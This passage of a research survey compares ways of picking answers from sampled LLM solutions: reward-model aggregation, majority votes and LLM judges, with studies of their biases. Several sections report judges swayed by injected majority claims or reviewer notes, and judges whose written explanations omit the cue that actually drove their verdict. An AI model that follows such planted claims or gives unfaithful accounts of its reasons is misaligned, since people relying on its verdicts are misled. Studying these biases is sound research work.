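The product picks the wrong solution because that solution has fewer scores below 1 to multiply. The minimum and the average pick the long correct one, and the last-step rule picks the one with the unfamiliar step. This doesn't make the last-step rule the best, because the 0.50 could just as well mark a real mistake. The product and the minimum would then be right to reject the solution, and the last-step rule would be wrong to accept it. No reduction rule can distinguish an error from a correct step that the reward model scores low because it is unfamiliar.

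*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) compared such rules on fixed pools of 32 solutions to problems from GSM8K and MATH. One rule used the product, and another used the geometric mean, which removes the effect of length by taking the product's Tth root for a solution of T steps. With a reward model from the Qwen family, the two rules chose different solutions on 216 of 500 MATH problems. The geometric mean was still right on nearly as many problems as the product (369 against 372), partly because both chosen answers were correct in 149 of the 216 disagreements.

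Zheng also deleted a necessary step from one solution, rescored it and put it back into the pool in place of another candidate. In all 14 combinations of seven reward models and two benchmarks, this changed the product's choice more often than the geometric mean's, by an average of 9.6 percentage points. Among the cases where neither rule had chosen the replaced candidate, every change was a switch to the solution with the missing step. The product can therefore score an incomplete derivation above a complete one. For the Qwen model, the difference was only one or two points and was not significant in an exact test, so the choice of rule probably explains few of that model's wrong selections.

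### Training against false positives

Agrawal and colleagues tried to cure the leniency that makes process reward models accept most wrong steps. Their method, PRISM, replaces the loss on single steps with a loss on pairs, each made of a correct and a wrong step that follow the same beginning:

L = −log σ( r(correct step) − r(wrong step) )

where σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the gap between the two scores grows. They formed about 26,000 pairs from the step labels of Lightman and colleagues, then expanded the set to roughly 220,000 by using later steps of a solution as wrong next steps. In a quadratic equation, for example, the final root is true but comes too early if the simplifications are still missing.

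PRISM, which started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, lowered the share of wrong steps accepted on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1% but raised the share of correct steps rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. The new loss seems to have been essential, because extra data with the old loss lowered the share of wrong steps accepted only to 67.0%.

When PRISM accepts a step, the odds that the step is correct rise by a factor of 1.85, compared with 1.38 for the original model. This is an improvement, but PRISM's additional rejections of correct steps matter more when few solutions are correct. If a solution is accepted only when every step passes, and errors on different steps are independent, a correct ten-step solution would pass 65% of the time with the original model and 26% with PRISM. In a pool with two such solutions, the chance of rejecting both would rise from 13% to 55%. Best-of-N is less affected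 because it compares scores instead of applying a threshold, and PRISM also lowers the scores of wrong solutions. Agrawal and colleagues name the trade-off between more reliable acceptances and more rejected correct steps as a limitation.

Two details of the training could work against unusual correct solutions. Using later steps as examples of wrong steps teaches the model to give a low score to a true statement that comes early, as happens in terse correct solutions. Agrawal and colleagues also dropped every pair in which the reward model scored the wrong step higher, because the model learned poorly from them, but those pairs contain the mistakes that hurt best-of-N most.

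In selection tests on 100 MATH problems and a set of programming tasks, PRISM improved on the original reward model with both Qwen and Llama generators. Agrawal and colleagues chose answers by summing scores, so these tests were weighted votes. The reported averages don't show how much of the improvement came from selecting correct answers that had been outvoted and how much came from not overturning correct majorities.

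### Consistency within a solution

PRISM was based on the premise that reward models accept plausible steps too easily. Xu and colleagues go further and argue that reward models judge whether a solution is coherent, not whether it solves the problem. To test this, they removed the question from the reward model's input, substituted a different question, changed the question's numbers, or cut some or all of the solution steps. They then measured how much the scores changed, how well the ranking of solutions was preserved, and how best-of-N performed.

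Removing the question generally changed the scores least. With 16 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a reward model of the same size raised average accuracy over four benchmarks from 64.4% to 67.4%. Accuracy was 67.2% without the question, but only 64.7% with another problem's question attached, which removed nearly all of the gain. So the reward model uses the question when there is one, but can often do without it, perhaps because a solution usually repeats the numbers and states what needs to be found.

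Removing the question did sometimes reduce accuracy. With eight solutions from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, an outcome reward model raised accuracy from 24.8% to 35.2%, but only to 32.2% without the question, a loss of nearly a third of the gain. With a mismatched question, accuracy was 24.0%, slightly worse than with no selection. These results support the claim that reward models rely heavily on the solution's own text, but not the stronger claim that they identify consistency instead of correctness, because internal consistency is itself good evidence of correctness.

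Consistency here is internal to a single solution, whereas "self-consistency" refers to agreement between solutions. The two could still be connected. When many solutions start from the same misreading of a question and contain no other errors, each is internally consistent, and a reward model that gives little weight to the question would score them all highly. Changing a number in the question changed the scores a lot, especially on GSM8K, so the models would probably detect a miscopied figure. A misunderstood phrase may be harder to detect. Xu and colleagues didn't compare common and rare answers, so they didn't test this connection.

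### The AceMath models against the vote

*The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the clearest cases of reward models doing worse than a plain count of answers. Zhao and colleagues used two AceMath reward models for mathematics, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, as baselines for an aggregator they had trained. The solutions came from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model that can reason at length before writing its solution ("thinking" mode) or skip that step. The problems came from two years each of AIME and HMMT, American competitions for strong school students, with 30 problems per contest. For each problem, they drew 128 solutions and split them into 16 pools of eight. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the 7B model's result before the 72B model's.

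| Mode and contest | One attempt | Vote | Best-of-8 | Weighted vote | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking, AIME24 | 50.9 | 67.9 | 59.4 / 56.6 | 64.1 / 62.3 | 76.5 |
| Thinking, AIME25 | 35.7 | 45.9 | 40.3 / 40.4 | 39.5 / 38.5 | 61.4 |
| Thinking, HMMT24 | 22.5 | 29.0 | 28.1 / 29.6 | 25.0 / 27.6 | 36.7 |
| Thinking, HMMT25 | 22.8 | 26.7 | 22.5 / 22.0 | 17.7 / 18.0 | 44.3 |
| Non-thinking, AIME24 | 11.8 | 18.1 | 23.3 / 26.3 | 24.0 / 26.5 | 32.8 |
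| Non-thinking, AIME25 | 10.0 | 15.4 | 18.4 / 18.6 | 18.4 / 18.8 | 24.5 |
| Non-thinking, HMMT24 | 6.3 | 8.8 | 7.4 / 10.2 | 8.4 / 9.7 | 16.1 |
| Non-thinking, HMMT25 | 3.4 | 7.3 | 8.9 / 9.0 | 8.4 / 8.1 | 14.1 |

The reward models beat the vote in 14 of 16 comparisons on non-thinking solutions, but in only one of 16 on thinking solutions. On thinking solutions from the larger Qwen3-8B, they lost all 16. Many of the gaps are small, given that one problem is worth 3.3 points, but the reversal between non-thinking and thinking solutions is too consistent to be due to chance on a few problems.

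Zhao and colleagues suggest that learned scorers help more when the generator's output is weak or noisy. This is partly because voting works poorly when only one attempt in ten is correct. But the reward models also did worse on thinking solutions. On AIME25, the 72B model's best-of-8 recovered 59% of the gap between a single attempt and a perfect selector for non-thinking solutions, but only 18% for thinking ones. A scorer of constant skill should have recovered a larger share for thinking solutions, because more of them are correct. For the scorer with normally distributed scores in the previous section, this share rises from 30% when one solution in eight is correct to 60% when three are.

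Wrong solutions written after long reasoning were probably harder for AceMath to recognise. They may be more polished, or unlike its training data because the AceMath models date from 2024, before Qwen3. The tables can't separate the effect of thinking mode from that of accuracy, because even the hardest contest in thinking mode had a higher single-attempt accuracy than the easiest contest without it.

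The weighted vote combines the vote and best-of-8, yet it did worse than both on three of the four thinking contests, and on HMMT25 it fell about five points below a single attempt. Zhao and colleagues derived the weights from the reward models' scores. If those weights could be negative, as raw reward-model outputs often are, summing them would have penalised an answer for being common, which might explain the drop. Summing scores did help in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), where adding up process scores by answer beat both the vote and the reward model alone, averaged over three generators.

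None of these averages measures performance on outvoted answers separately. On AIME25 in thinking mode, coverage exceeds the vote's accuracy by 15.5 points, so the correct answer was present but lost the vote in about 15.5% of pools. Best-of-8 with the 7B model scored 5.6 points below the vote, which could happen whether it selected the correct answer in none of those pools or in half of them.

### Solutions that count against their answer

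A weight below zero can also be deliberate. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, asked how a vote should use process reward scores, and derived the following weight for a solution with score s:

w = log [ P(s | correct) / P(s | wrong) ] + log [ q(m − 1) / (1 − q) ]

Here q is the probability that the generator answers this question correctly and m is the number of different answers in the pool. The answer with the largest total weight wins. If a score of 0.2 is three times as common among wrong solutions as among correct ones, it contributes log(1/3), or about −1.1, so a solution with that score counts against its answer. These negative weights belong to low-scoring solutions and are what one would expect from a reward model that works. Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*,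 states the result too loosely, describing the best weight on the reward model itself as often negative, as if one should do the opposite of what it recommends.

The derivation assumes that solutions are independent given the true answer, that each score depends only on its own solution and the true answer, and that all wrong answers are equally likely. The last assumption fails when many solutions share one misreading. To draw the best weights, Kuang and colleagues also estimated both terms separately for each question from the true labels, which nobody has when choosing an answer. These labels can strongly affect which answer the rule returns. In the earlier pool of eight, q is 0.25 and m is 3, so the second term is −0.41 for every solution. If the reward model carried no information, the rule would return the answer with the fewest solutions, because the labels show that the generator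 is usually wrong on this question.

In practice, they fit a threshold b on questions with known answers and weight each vote by s − b, or by the log-odds of s minus the log-odds of b. A solution then helps its answer only if it scores above the threshold. The best b was above zero for every generator. In the pool of eight, the ordinary weighted vote returned the wrong answer, 12, by 3.51 to 1.47. Subtracting 0.70 from every score leaves 0.01 for 12, 0.07 for the correct answer, 18, and −0.40 for 9, so the outvoted answer wins. Any b below 0.68 would still have returned 12, but a threshold this high would also overturn correct majorities whose solutions had only middling scores.

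With 32 solutions per MATH problem, averaged over five generators, the benefit depended on the reward model:

| Reward model | Vote | Best-of-32 | Weighted vote | Weighted vote with log-odds threshold | Weights from true labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 57.1 | 61.8 | 60.8 | 63.3 | 66.5 |
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 57.1 | 52.7 | 57.4 | 57.6 | 61.7 |

The threshold added 2.5 points with the first reward model and almost nothing with the second. The remaining gap to the last column comes mostly from not knowing each question's difficulty. Kuang and colleagues found that the best weights varied widely between questions, and that for most reward models their estimate of q was off by more than 0.2 on average. They also tried and failed to train a model to predict the weights for each question. This is a serious obstacle for outvoted answers, because the right weights depend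 on knowing that the generator tends to fail on the question.

Shu proposes that negative weights can also arise because the reward model shares the generator's errors, so subtracting its score cancels them. He did not test this on a process reward model, and the formula produces negative weights even without shared errors. His experiments do show that a scorer can be less accurate on close votes than overall. In a small programming test, a language-model verifier was right 87% of the time overall but on only 5 of 14 closely split votes. In his main mathematics experiment, a different verifier was right 86% of the time both overall and on closely split votes.

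### Popularity or noise

A scorer that favoured popular answers would give common wrong answers higher scores than rare wrong answers to the same question when the reasoning is equally good. Neither the AceMath comparison nor the PRISM experiments measured this. The AceMath results are evidence against a strong preference, because a scorer that followed frequency would have reproduced the vote instead of finishing ten points below it on one set of solutions and eight above it on another. Noisy scoring and leniency towards wrong steps are enough to explain the results of both studies.

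Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, ran a more direct test, and their evidence points the other way. They sorted MATH problems by how often the generator solved them and found that best-of-N did worse than the vote on the easiest problems and better on the hardest. This result alone shows little, because picking a sample at random would also do worse than the vote where the vote is nearly always right and better where it is nearly always wrong. They also took the highest-scored wrong solution to each problem and counted how many samples shared its answer. For most problems, fewer than five did, and common wrong answers rarely had the top score. They conclude that reward models struggle with rare wrong answers because the models' training data contain few of them.

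The count needs a baseline, and they don't give one. If 28 of 32 solutions are correct, no wrong answer can occur more than four times, so on easy problems the top-scored wrong answer is rare whatever the reward model does. On harder problems, the best score among ten wrong solutions with ten different answers will still, more often than not, beat the best score among four that share an answer. A fair test would compare each wrong answer's chance of getting the top score with its share of the wrong solutions. Their proposed remedy raised accuracy, but it includes a score-weighted vote, which restores the advantage of common answers.

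In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies, up to about 256,000, as a one-token reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models overvalued frequent tokens, so it is plausible that familiar wording raises a solution's score too. But the study shows a preference for common words, not common answers, and a word that is frequent in the language need not belong to the most frequent answer in a pool. These were also models of human preference scoring replies to questions of value, with no reasoning to check.

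## How popularity and appearance sway language-model judges

Unlike a reward model, a language-model judge can read a whole pool at once, along with any comments about it, such as a vote count. Suppose a judge reads the earlier pool of eight and picks 12, the wrong answer that five solutions share, over the correct 18. It may have followed the majority, because the prompt gave the vote count or because five of the solutions reached the same answer. It may have misread the question as those five solutions did. Or it may have preferred a solution with longer working or a tidier layout. Hiding the vote count would stop a judge from following the majority, but it wouldn't correct a misreading that the judge shares with the samples.

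### Telling the causes apart

An experiment could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. The judge first compares a solution that ends in 12 with one that ends in 18, without any counts, and then compares them again with a note that five of eight solutions answered 12. If its choice changes, the note is responsible. Next, another model rewrites both solutions to the same length and layout while keeping their arguments. If a judge that had picked 12 now picks 18, appearance caused its earlier choice. If it still picks 12, the judge then solves the question many times without seeing any candidate solutions. A judge that mostly answers 12 on its own probably makes the same mistake as the samples.

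The judge's written explanation is a poor substitute for such an experiment. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), labels giving a response's supposed date or author shifted the verdicts, but the labels never appeared in the judges' explanations, which cited clarity, fluency or completeness instead. The tests didn't use reasoning problems, but a judge that followed a vote count could similarly give careful algebra as its reason and leave out the count.

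### A false claim about the majority

Bandwagon tests measure whether a judge is swayed by a claim that most people prefer one answer. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) added a sentence such as "90% believe that R1 is better" to the judge's instructions and counted how many verdicts on 150 pairs of responses stayed the same. An earlier test suite, CoBBLEr, covered six biases, including this one. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), it found signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons for all six biases combined.

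*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models trained to reason at length are better at resisting such claims. The researchers told the models that the majority favored a wrong answer, and measured accuracy with and without this claim. Four of their datasets contained pairs of responses with a known human preference, and four contained multiple-choice questions with ten options. The table gives accuracy in percent for one dataset of each kind.

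| Judge | Preference pairs (Emerton-DPO), without → with the claim | Maths questions, without → with the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 76 → 65 | 55 → 56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75 → 19 | 43 → 37 |
| R1-70b (Llama 3.3 trained to reason) | 73 → 29 | 37 → 37 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 → 25 | 56 → 54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 73 → 37 | 92 → 82 |

In Wang and colleagues' results on four preference sets, the reasoning model lost less accuracy than its counterpart from the same family in seven of eight comparisons. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, lost the least on all four sets. These figures don't support the paper's description of reasoning models as more vulnerable.

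The claim lowered accuracy much less on the maths questions, where the average fell from 57% to 53%. This small drop is hard to interpret because accuracy without any manipulation varied between the study's experiments, from 37% to 57% for R1-70b on maths. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy without manipulation varied only from 92% to 97%, so its drop to 82% is probably real. The questions were also multiple-choice, so the models chose an answer and had no sampled solutions to compare.

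Wang and colleagues saw a common pattern in the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and R1-70b wrote before their verdicts. The models began with their own evaluation, wrote that it conflicted with the majority, and then adjusted their criteria until these favored the majority answer. Long written reasoning may therefore reveal an influence that a short explanation leaves out.

Newer judges seem less easily swayed. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, ran a bandwagon test on 500 pairs of chat responses. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 95.4% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 90.2% and gpt-oss-120b 88.4%. The bandwagon claim can have caused at most the 5% to 12% of choices that were wrong, and some of those may be ordinary mistakes, since they don't report accuracy without the claim.

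Popularity can also affect the score of a single solution. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) appended a note such as "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful" without changing the answer. Across seven kinds of cue, including this one, negative cues lowered scores a lot, while positive cues had a smaller effect. If vote counts work the same way, telling a judge that only two of eight solutions support 18 would lower the score for 18 more than telling it that five support 12 would raise the score for 12.

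The usual remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Wang and colleagues compared three additions: advice to resist popular opinion, a general request to check for bias, and five worked examples. On Truthy-DPO, another preference set, the majority claim lowered average accuracy from 64% to 47%. The advice raised it to 66%, the request to 57%, and the examples to 74%, ten points above the accuracy without the claim. In the example they print, 90% of students choose a wrong chemical formula. If the others are similar, they may have taught the models to avoid any option that comes with a majority claim, which is always the wrong one in this test. On chemistry questions, the claim hadn't changed the average accuracy of 50%, but the request to check for bias raised it to 58% and the advice lowered it to 48%.

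Xu and colleagues instead changed the judge's activations. They found a direction along which the activations for inputs with a cue differ from those for inputs without one. Subtracting this direction largely removed the cue's effect, and adding it when there was no cue reproduced the bias. Random changes of the same size had about a tenth of the effect. The method requires access to the model's internals, and they tested it on models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

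### An answer that recurs in the pool

In the bandwagon tests, the majority claim favours the wrong answer, so a judge loses no accuracy by ignoring it. A real vote count is useful evidence because the majority answer is usually right. A judge that gives popularity no weight could therefore pass every bandwagon test and still do worse than a plain vote on easy questions. A judge that had learned to distrust popular answers would do even worse on them.

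A judge may also respond differently to repetition than to a stated count. Five differently worded arguments for the wrong answer, 12, might be more convincing than one, or they might give the judge five chances to notice the mistake. A test of repetition alone could keep one correct and one wrong solution fixed, add paraphrases of the wrong one, and never mention a count. The judge should always choose between the same two solutions, with the paraphrases as background, because even a random pick from the whole set would return 12 more often as its copies multiplied. The bandwagon tests of Ye, Wang, Yin, Xu and their colleagues all vary a statement about popularity, not the number of times an argument appears.

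Showing the judge one solution per answer would remove the repetition. With the pool of eight, the judge would read three solutions, and a random pick would return 18 one time in three instead of one in four. But the chance of returning 9, a wrong answer with only one solution, would rise from one in eight to one in three. This remedy helps every rare answer, right or wrong, and discards any evidence provided by the number of solutions that reach each answer. Its success depends on which solution represents each answer, since a muddled argument for 18 could lose to a clear one for 12. The bandwagon studies measured the effect of instructions, so they don't show how much this remedy would help. Hiding the final answers, as Ji and colleagues did, leaves the repetition in place.

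### Masked numbers and swapped answers

*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) examines whether judges of mathematics respond to reasoning or to writing style. Its models are now old, but the design is still useful. Eight open models solved problems from GSM8K, MATH and the multiple-choice set AQUA-RAT, then judged pairs of solutions in both orders. When exactly one solution was correct, the best judge, Qwen 2 72B, chose it 86% of the time on GSM8K and 80% on MATH. The models with fewer than 10 billion parameters chose it about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

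Stephan and colleagues had judges choose between two solutions. A vote can't settle a disagreement between two, so they compared the judges with the accuracy of the better candidate model on its own. Only one judge, Qwen 2 72B, reliably improved on that baseline. Judges did worst when the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong, and the difference in ability between the two candidates explained more than 69% of the variation in judging accuracy. Stephan and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincingly. But stronger models' wrong solutions may also contain subtler mistakes, or mistakes the judge would make itself, so the correlation alone doesn't show that style is responsible. If one model wrote all the solutions, a preference for the style of stronger models gives the judge no reason to choose one over another.

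Stephan and colleagues ran two further tests with altered solutions. When they swapped the two candidates' final answers but left the reasoning unchanged, the four larger judges still picked the same candidate in 71% to 79% of cases. When they replaced every number with an X and told the judge to assess only the reasoning, the choice stayed the same in 45% to 63% of cases, and in up to 18% the judge gave no usable verdict. The researchers conclude that judges rely heavily on writing style.

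The swapping test is weak evidence for this. After the swap, the sound argument ends in the wrong answer and the faulty one in the right answer, so a judge that follows the argument should keep its first choice. The test does count against the opposite weakness, which Ye and colleagues call fallacy oversight, where a judge ignores errors in the reasoning and looks only at the final answer. Such a judge would have switched to the other candidate after the swap.

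Masking the numbers is more informative because the judge can no longer check the arithmetic. Excluding cases without a verdict, three of the judges repeated their choice 67% to 68% of the time, and the fourth, Yi 1.5 34B, did so 55% of the time. Coin flips would give about 50%. So something other than the numbers affected the verdicts, though much less than the raw percentages suggest. It could be the method the model chose rather than style, because a masked solution still shows the method.

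A judge that prefers familiar methods could favour popular answers even when it can't see how many samples gave each answer. *BiasScope* (2026) describes a judge that rejected a more detailed and accurate geometry solution in favour of one that applied Thales' theorem directly. If most samples reach the same wrong answer by a familiar method, such a judge would choose the majority answer. The example doesn't show how common this familiarity bias is.

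Stephan and colleagues also sorted the problems by how many different answers the eight models gave. When only one solution in a pair was correct, judging accuracy on GSM8K and MATH stayed fairly stable as that number grew. Disagreement among the solvers therefore seems to have had little effect on judges that saw only two solutions. This tests outvoted answers only indirectly, because the number of different answers doesn't show which answer was most common.

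### Length, layout, order and authorship

Yin and colleagues measured how length and layout affect judges' choices in grade-school mathematics, using 500 pairs of solutions for each. In the layout test, the wrong solution had typeset equations and headings, while the correct one was plain text. They compared a standard prompt, a prompt that warned about the bias, and a self-critique in which the judge checked its first verdict for that bias and then decided again. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

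| Judge | Length: standard / warning / self-critique | Layout: standard / warning / self-critique |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0 / 95.2 / 98.6 | 97.6 / 96.8 / 98.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.0 / 94.4 / 95.8 | 95.2 / 94.6 / 97.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76.4 / 75.4 / 91.6 | 91.2 / 90.8 / 95.6 |

Warnings slightly lowered accuracy in five of the six cases, while self-critique raised it in all six. Much of the gain seems to come from naming the bias. When Claude Opus 4.6 looked for "any systematic bias" instead, it scored 94.8% on length, barely above the standard prompt, and 97.4% on layout, slightly below it. In the layout test, the better-formatted solution is always wrong, so a critic that overcorrected and always chose the plainer text would get a perfect score. Testing whether self-critique removes the bias or reverses it would require pairs in which the correct solution is the better-formatted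 one.

Text that adds no reasoning can also earn a wrong answer a better verdict, as Wang and colleagues found.

On the ten-option maths questions, the five models' average accuracy was 64% when the correct answer came first and 54% when it came last. On preference pairs, by contrast, the models tended to favour the later response. Order hardly affected DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on maths, which was 97% at baseline and 96% when the correct option was last. Telling the models to ignore position had almost no effect on chemistry questions, raising average accuracy from 50% to 52% with the correct option first and from 42% to 43% with it last.

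Shuffling the solutions, or judging each pair in both orders as Stephan and colleagues did, stops position from consistently favoring one solution, but it doesn't make the judge better at reading solutions. A judge that always picks the first of two will be right half the time after shuffling. Judging both orders exposes this bias, because the verdict changes when the solutions are swapped.

There is less evidence on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output. Yin and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 either that the verdict under review was its own or that it came from another model. On the length test, accuracy after review was 98.2% when the verdict was labelled as its own and 98.4% when it was labelled as another model's. On the layout test, it was 98.2% in both cases. The judge therefore didn't defend a verdict merely because of its label, but the experiment didn't test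 whether a judge favours solutions that it wrote, which would matter most in a pool drawn from several models.

### Wrong proofs that pass

A proof is harder to judge than a solution with a numerical answer, because no final number can confirm the argument. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judge 204 proofs from recent competitions. They report precision, the share of accepted proofs that are correct, and recall, the share of correct proofs that the judge accepts. They also tested the judge on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to 19 hard problems with known numerical answers. The table gives the results in percent, with each verdict decided by a majority of five judgments.

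| Prompt | Proofs: precision / recall | Numerical answers: precision / recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General | 18.3 / 99.9 | 58.2 / 74.9 |
| OPC, written for proofs | 22.9 / 100.0 | 60.4 / 67.4 |
| GIMO, written for proofs and stricter | 57.6 / 87.1 | 64.9 / 15.5 |
| OPC, after training the judge | 54.0 / 94.6 | 62.6 / 17.2 |

With the general prompt, the judge accepted almost every correct proof, but it also accepted about 45 wrong proofs for every ten correct ones in the set. The strict prompt reduced the 45 to about six but rejected roughly one correct proof in eight. Overall, the change of wording greatly improved the judge's performance on proofs.

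On numerical problems, the strict prompt helped far less. With equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, a precision of 58.2% means that a solution's odds of being correct are 1.4 times higher once the judge accepts it. The strict prompt raised this factor only to 1.8 and rejected 84% of the solutions with the right answer. Some of those rejections may have been fair, because bad reasoning can still lead to a right answer.

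The trained judge, which Mahdavi and colleagues rewarded for matching human verdicts on proofs, showed the same contrast. With the OPC prompt, its precision rose from 22.9% to 54.0% on proofs but only from 60.4% to 62.6% on numerical problems. The researchers suspect it learned to recognise missing justifications and other signs of a poor proof without getting better at checking the mathematics.

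A benchmark can hide this weakness. One simple rule, tested on the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of proofs with human verdicts, rejected every proof for a problem that mentioned a triangle and accepted other proofs if the text contained a row of three dashes. It was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. The rule worked because the models often failed at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, separated sections with dashes. Such clues are useless when a benchmark includes equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each model to each problem, as the numerical test does.

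Mahdavi and colleagues tested a stronger judge, GPT-5, on 48 proofs of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven, or about 15%. Giving it a correct solution or taking the majority of five verdicts didn't stop it from accepting wrong proofs. If a judge accepted 15% of wrong proofs and every correct one, and one proof in twenty were correct, only about a quarter of the proofs it accepted would be correct.

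Mahdavi and colleagues had a model divide each proof into steps, judge every step, and accept the proof only if all of them passed. This raised precision but substantially lowered recall and overall accuracy, because one mistaken objection was enough to reject a correct proof.

Combining two kinds of judging worked better for selection. A knockout tournament of pairwise comparisons first reduces the pool, and the judge then assesses each remaining solution many times and returns the one with the highest average score. With GPT-OSS-120B as both solver and judge, the combination clearly beat majority voting on competition problems with numerical answers. On one olympiad problem at the limit of the model's ability, the tournament reduced 256 sampled proofs to 16, and the judge assessed each of those 32 times. This method selected a correct proof in half of the attempts, while a simpler comparison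 method never did.

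## Whether judges get worse as correct answers get rarer

A judge could help most when the correct answer is outvoted, but it may also be least reliable then, because a question that a model rarely solves is probably hard to judge as well. Ji and colleagues tested this on more than 15,000 questions, using a judge that ranked the solutions in each pool.

### Measuring a judge within one question

They scored the rankings by rank AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one from the same pool. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0.5. In the earlier pool of eight, the reward model got eight of the twelve pairs right, so its rank AUC was 0.67.

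Both solutions in a pair answer the same question, so a judge gets no credit for telling easy questions from hard ones, as it would under many other measures. Suppose a judge scores every solution to an easy question 0.9 and every solution to a hard one 0.3. Its scores would correlate well with correctness across a test set, but they would be useless for choosing among solutions to the same question.

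Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the size of this effect. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 chat prompts, and Landesberg compared the scores with stored quality ratings. Over all responses, the correlation was 0.47. Subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of numbers, which leaves only the differences between responses to the same prompt, lowered it to 0.27. Returning the top-scored response achieved 21% of the possible gain, defined as

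(quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best response − quality of a random choice)

with each quality averaged over the prompts. Part of the problem was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores. Two responses to the same prompt received equal scores 67% of the time, which left many choices to chance.

Chat responses have no correct answers, but Landesberg also tested 512 MATH problems with 32 solutions each. The correlation with correctness was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within problems, and selection achieved 30% of the possible gain. The two correlations were closer than for chat responses because correctness varied mostly between solutions to the same problem.

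Asking the judge to compare responses directly reduces ties, but it did not always improve selection. When GPT-5 chose between two chat responses, direct comparison raised the share of the possible gain it captured from 21% to 61%. With four responses, comparing all six pairs worked less well than scoring each response separately. GPT-4.1-mini captured 12% of the possible gain with pairwise comparison and 26% with separate scoring on 100 prompts, while GPT-5 captured 69% and 80% on 40 prompts.

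### Rankings at different levels of availability

In Ji and colleagues' main experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Flash both wrote and ranked solutions to questions from four multiple-choice sets: MMLU-Pro (college-level subjects), GPQA, MedXpertQA (medicine) and MuSR (reasoning about short stories). The model made 16 attempts at each question, and up to 128 if these produced too few correct or wrong solutions. All valid attempts counted towards the question's availability. The researchers then drew pools of eight, which gave 823,988 pairs of a correct and a wrong solution.

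They grouped the pairs by availability in steps of two percentage points. In the lowest group, rank AUC fell below 0.5, meaning that the judge ranked the wrong solution above the correct one more often than not. It rose steeply from there, and they summarised the rise with an S-shaped curve:

AUC(p) = 0.5 + A · σ( β · [logit(p) − logit(m)] )

Here p is availability, σ is the logistic function, and logit(p) is log[p/(1 − p)]. A is the total rise above chance, β sets the steepness, and m is the availability at which half of the rise is complete. The fitted m was 14.7%, and the curve explained 90% of the variation between groups (R² = 0.90). At this midpoint the judge already has half of its eventual advantage over chance, so m isn't a threshold below which the judge is useless. The curve can't go below 0.5, so it can't capture the worst result.

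The midpoint moved only to 13.6% when availability was measured from the first 16 attempts alone, so any distortion from taking extra attempts at difficult questions was small. The relation also didn't depend on how many correct solutions the judge saw, which was a more serious concern because questions with low availability usually produce pools with few correct solutions. With pools of exactly two correct and six wrong solutions for 12,184 questions, the midpoint was 12.2%, with an R² of 0.89.

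The midpoint varied widely between sets of questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, it was 28.6% for multiple-choice questions and 36.9% for open ones. A language model marked the open answers against reference answers and agreed with a human check on 120 of 124. Ji and colleagues present these higher midpoints as a feature of extremely hard questions, but the midpoint on GPQA alone was 29.8%. MMLU-Pro, with a midpoint of 13.8%, supplied 78% of the pairs in the main experiment, so the overall midpoint of 14.7% mostly describes that set. On MuSR, rank AUC in pools of two correct and six wrong solutions averaged 0.56, barely above chance.

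The overall pattern changed little when another model, Mimo v2.5, judged DeepSeek's solutions, and rank AUC again rose strongly with availability. Changing the generator, however, could make the relation almost disappear. Mimo answered the same 12,477 questions with its optional reasoning on and then off, and DeepSeek ranked both sets of solutions. The average rank AUC was 0.849 in both cases. With reasoning on, rank AUC rose steeply with availability (midpoint 19.0%, R² = 0.93). With reasoning off, the curve was nearly flat (R² = 0.02), so DeepSeek ranked Mimo's rare correct solutions about as well as its common ones.

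The prompts may explain the flat curve. To vary the solutions, each prompt named one answer option for the model to consider, cycling through the options across attempts. The model could choose another option, but without reasoning it may often have chosen the named one. Correct answers would then be rare on easy questions as well as hard ones. The non-reasoning solutions to MMLU-Pro fell into only 20 of the 50 availability groups, compared with 49 for the reasoning ones, and such a narrow range lowers R² by itself. On GPQA, the relation was still visible without reasoning, with an R² of 0.69.

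### What the rankings do for accuracy

Ji and colleagues then applied several selection rules to the same stored solutions and rankings. They used 81,390 pools of eight solutions from 16,278 questions, which now included the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam.

| Rule | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| One random solution | 42.53 |
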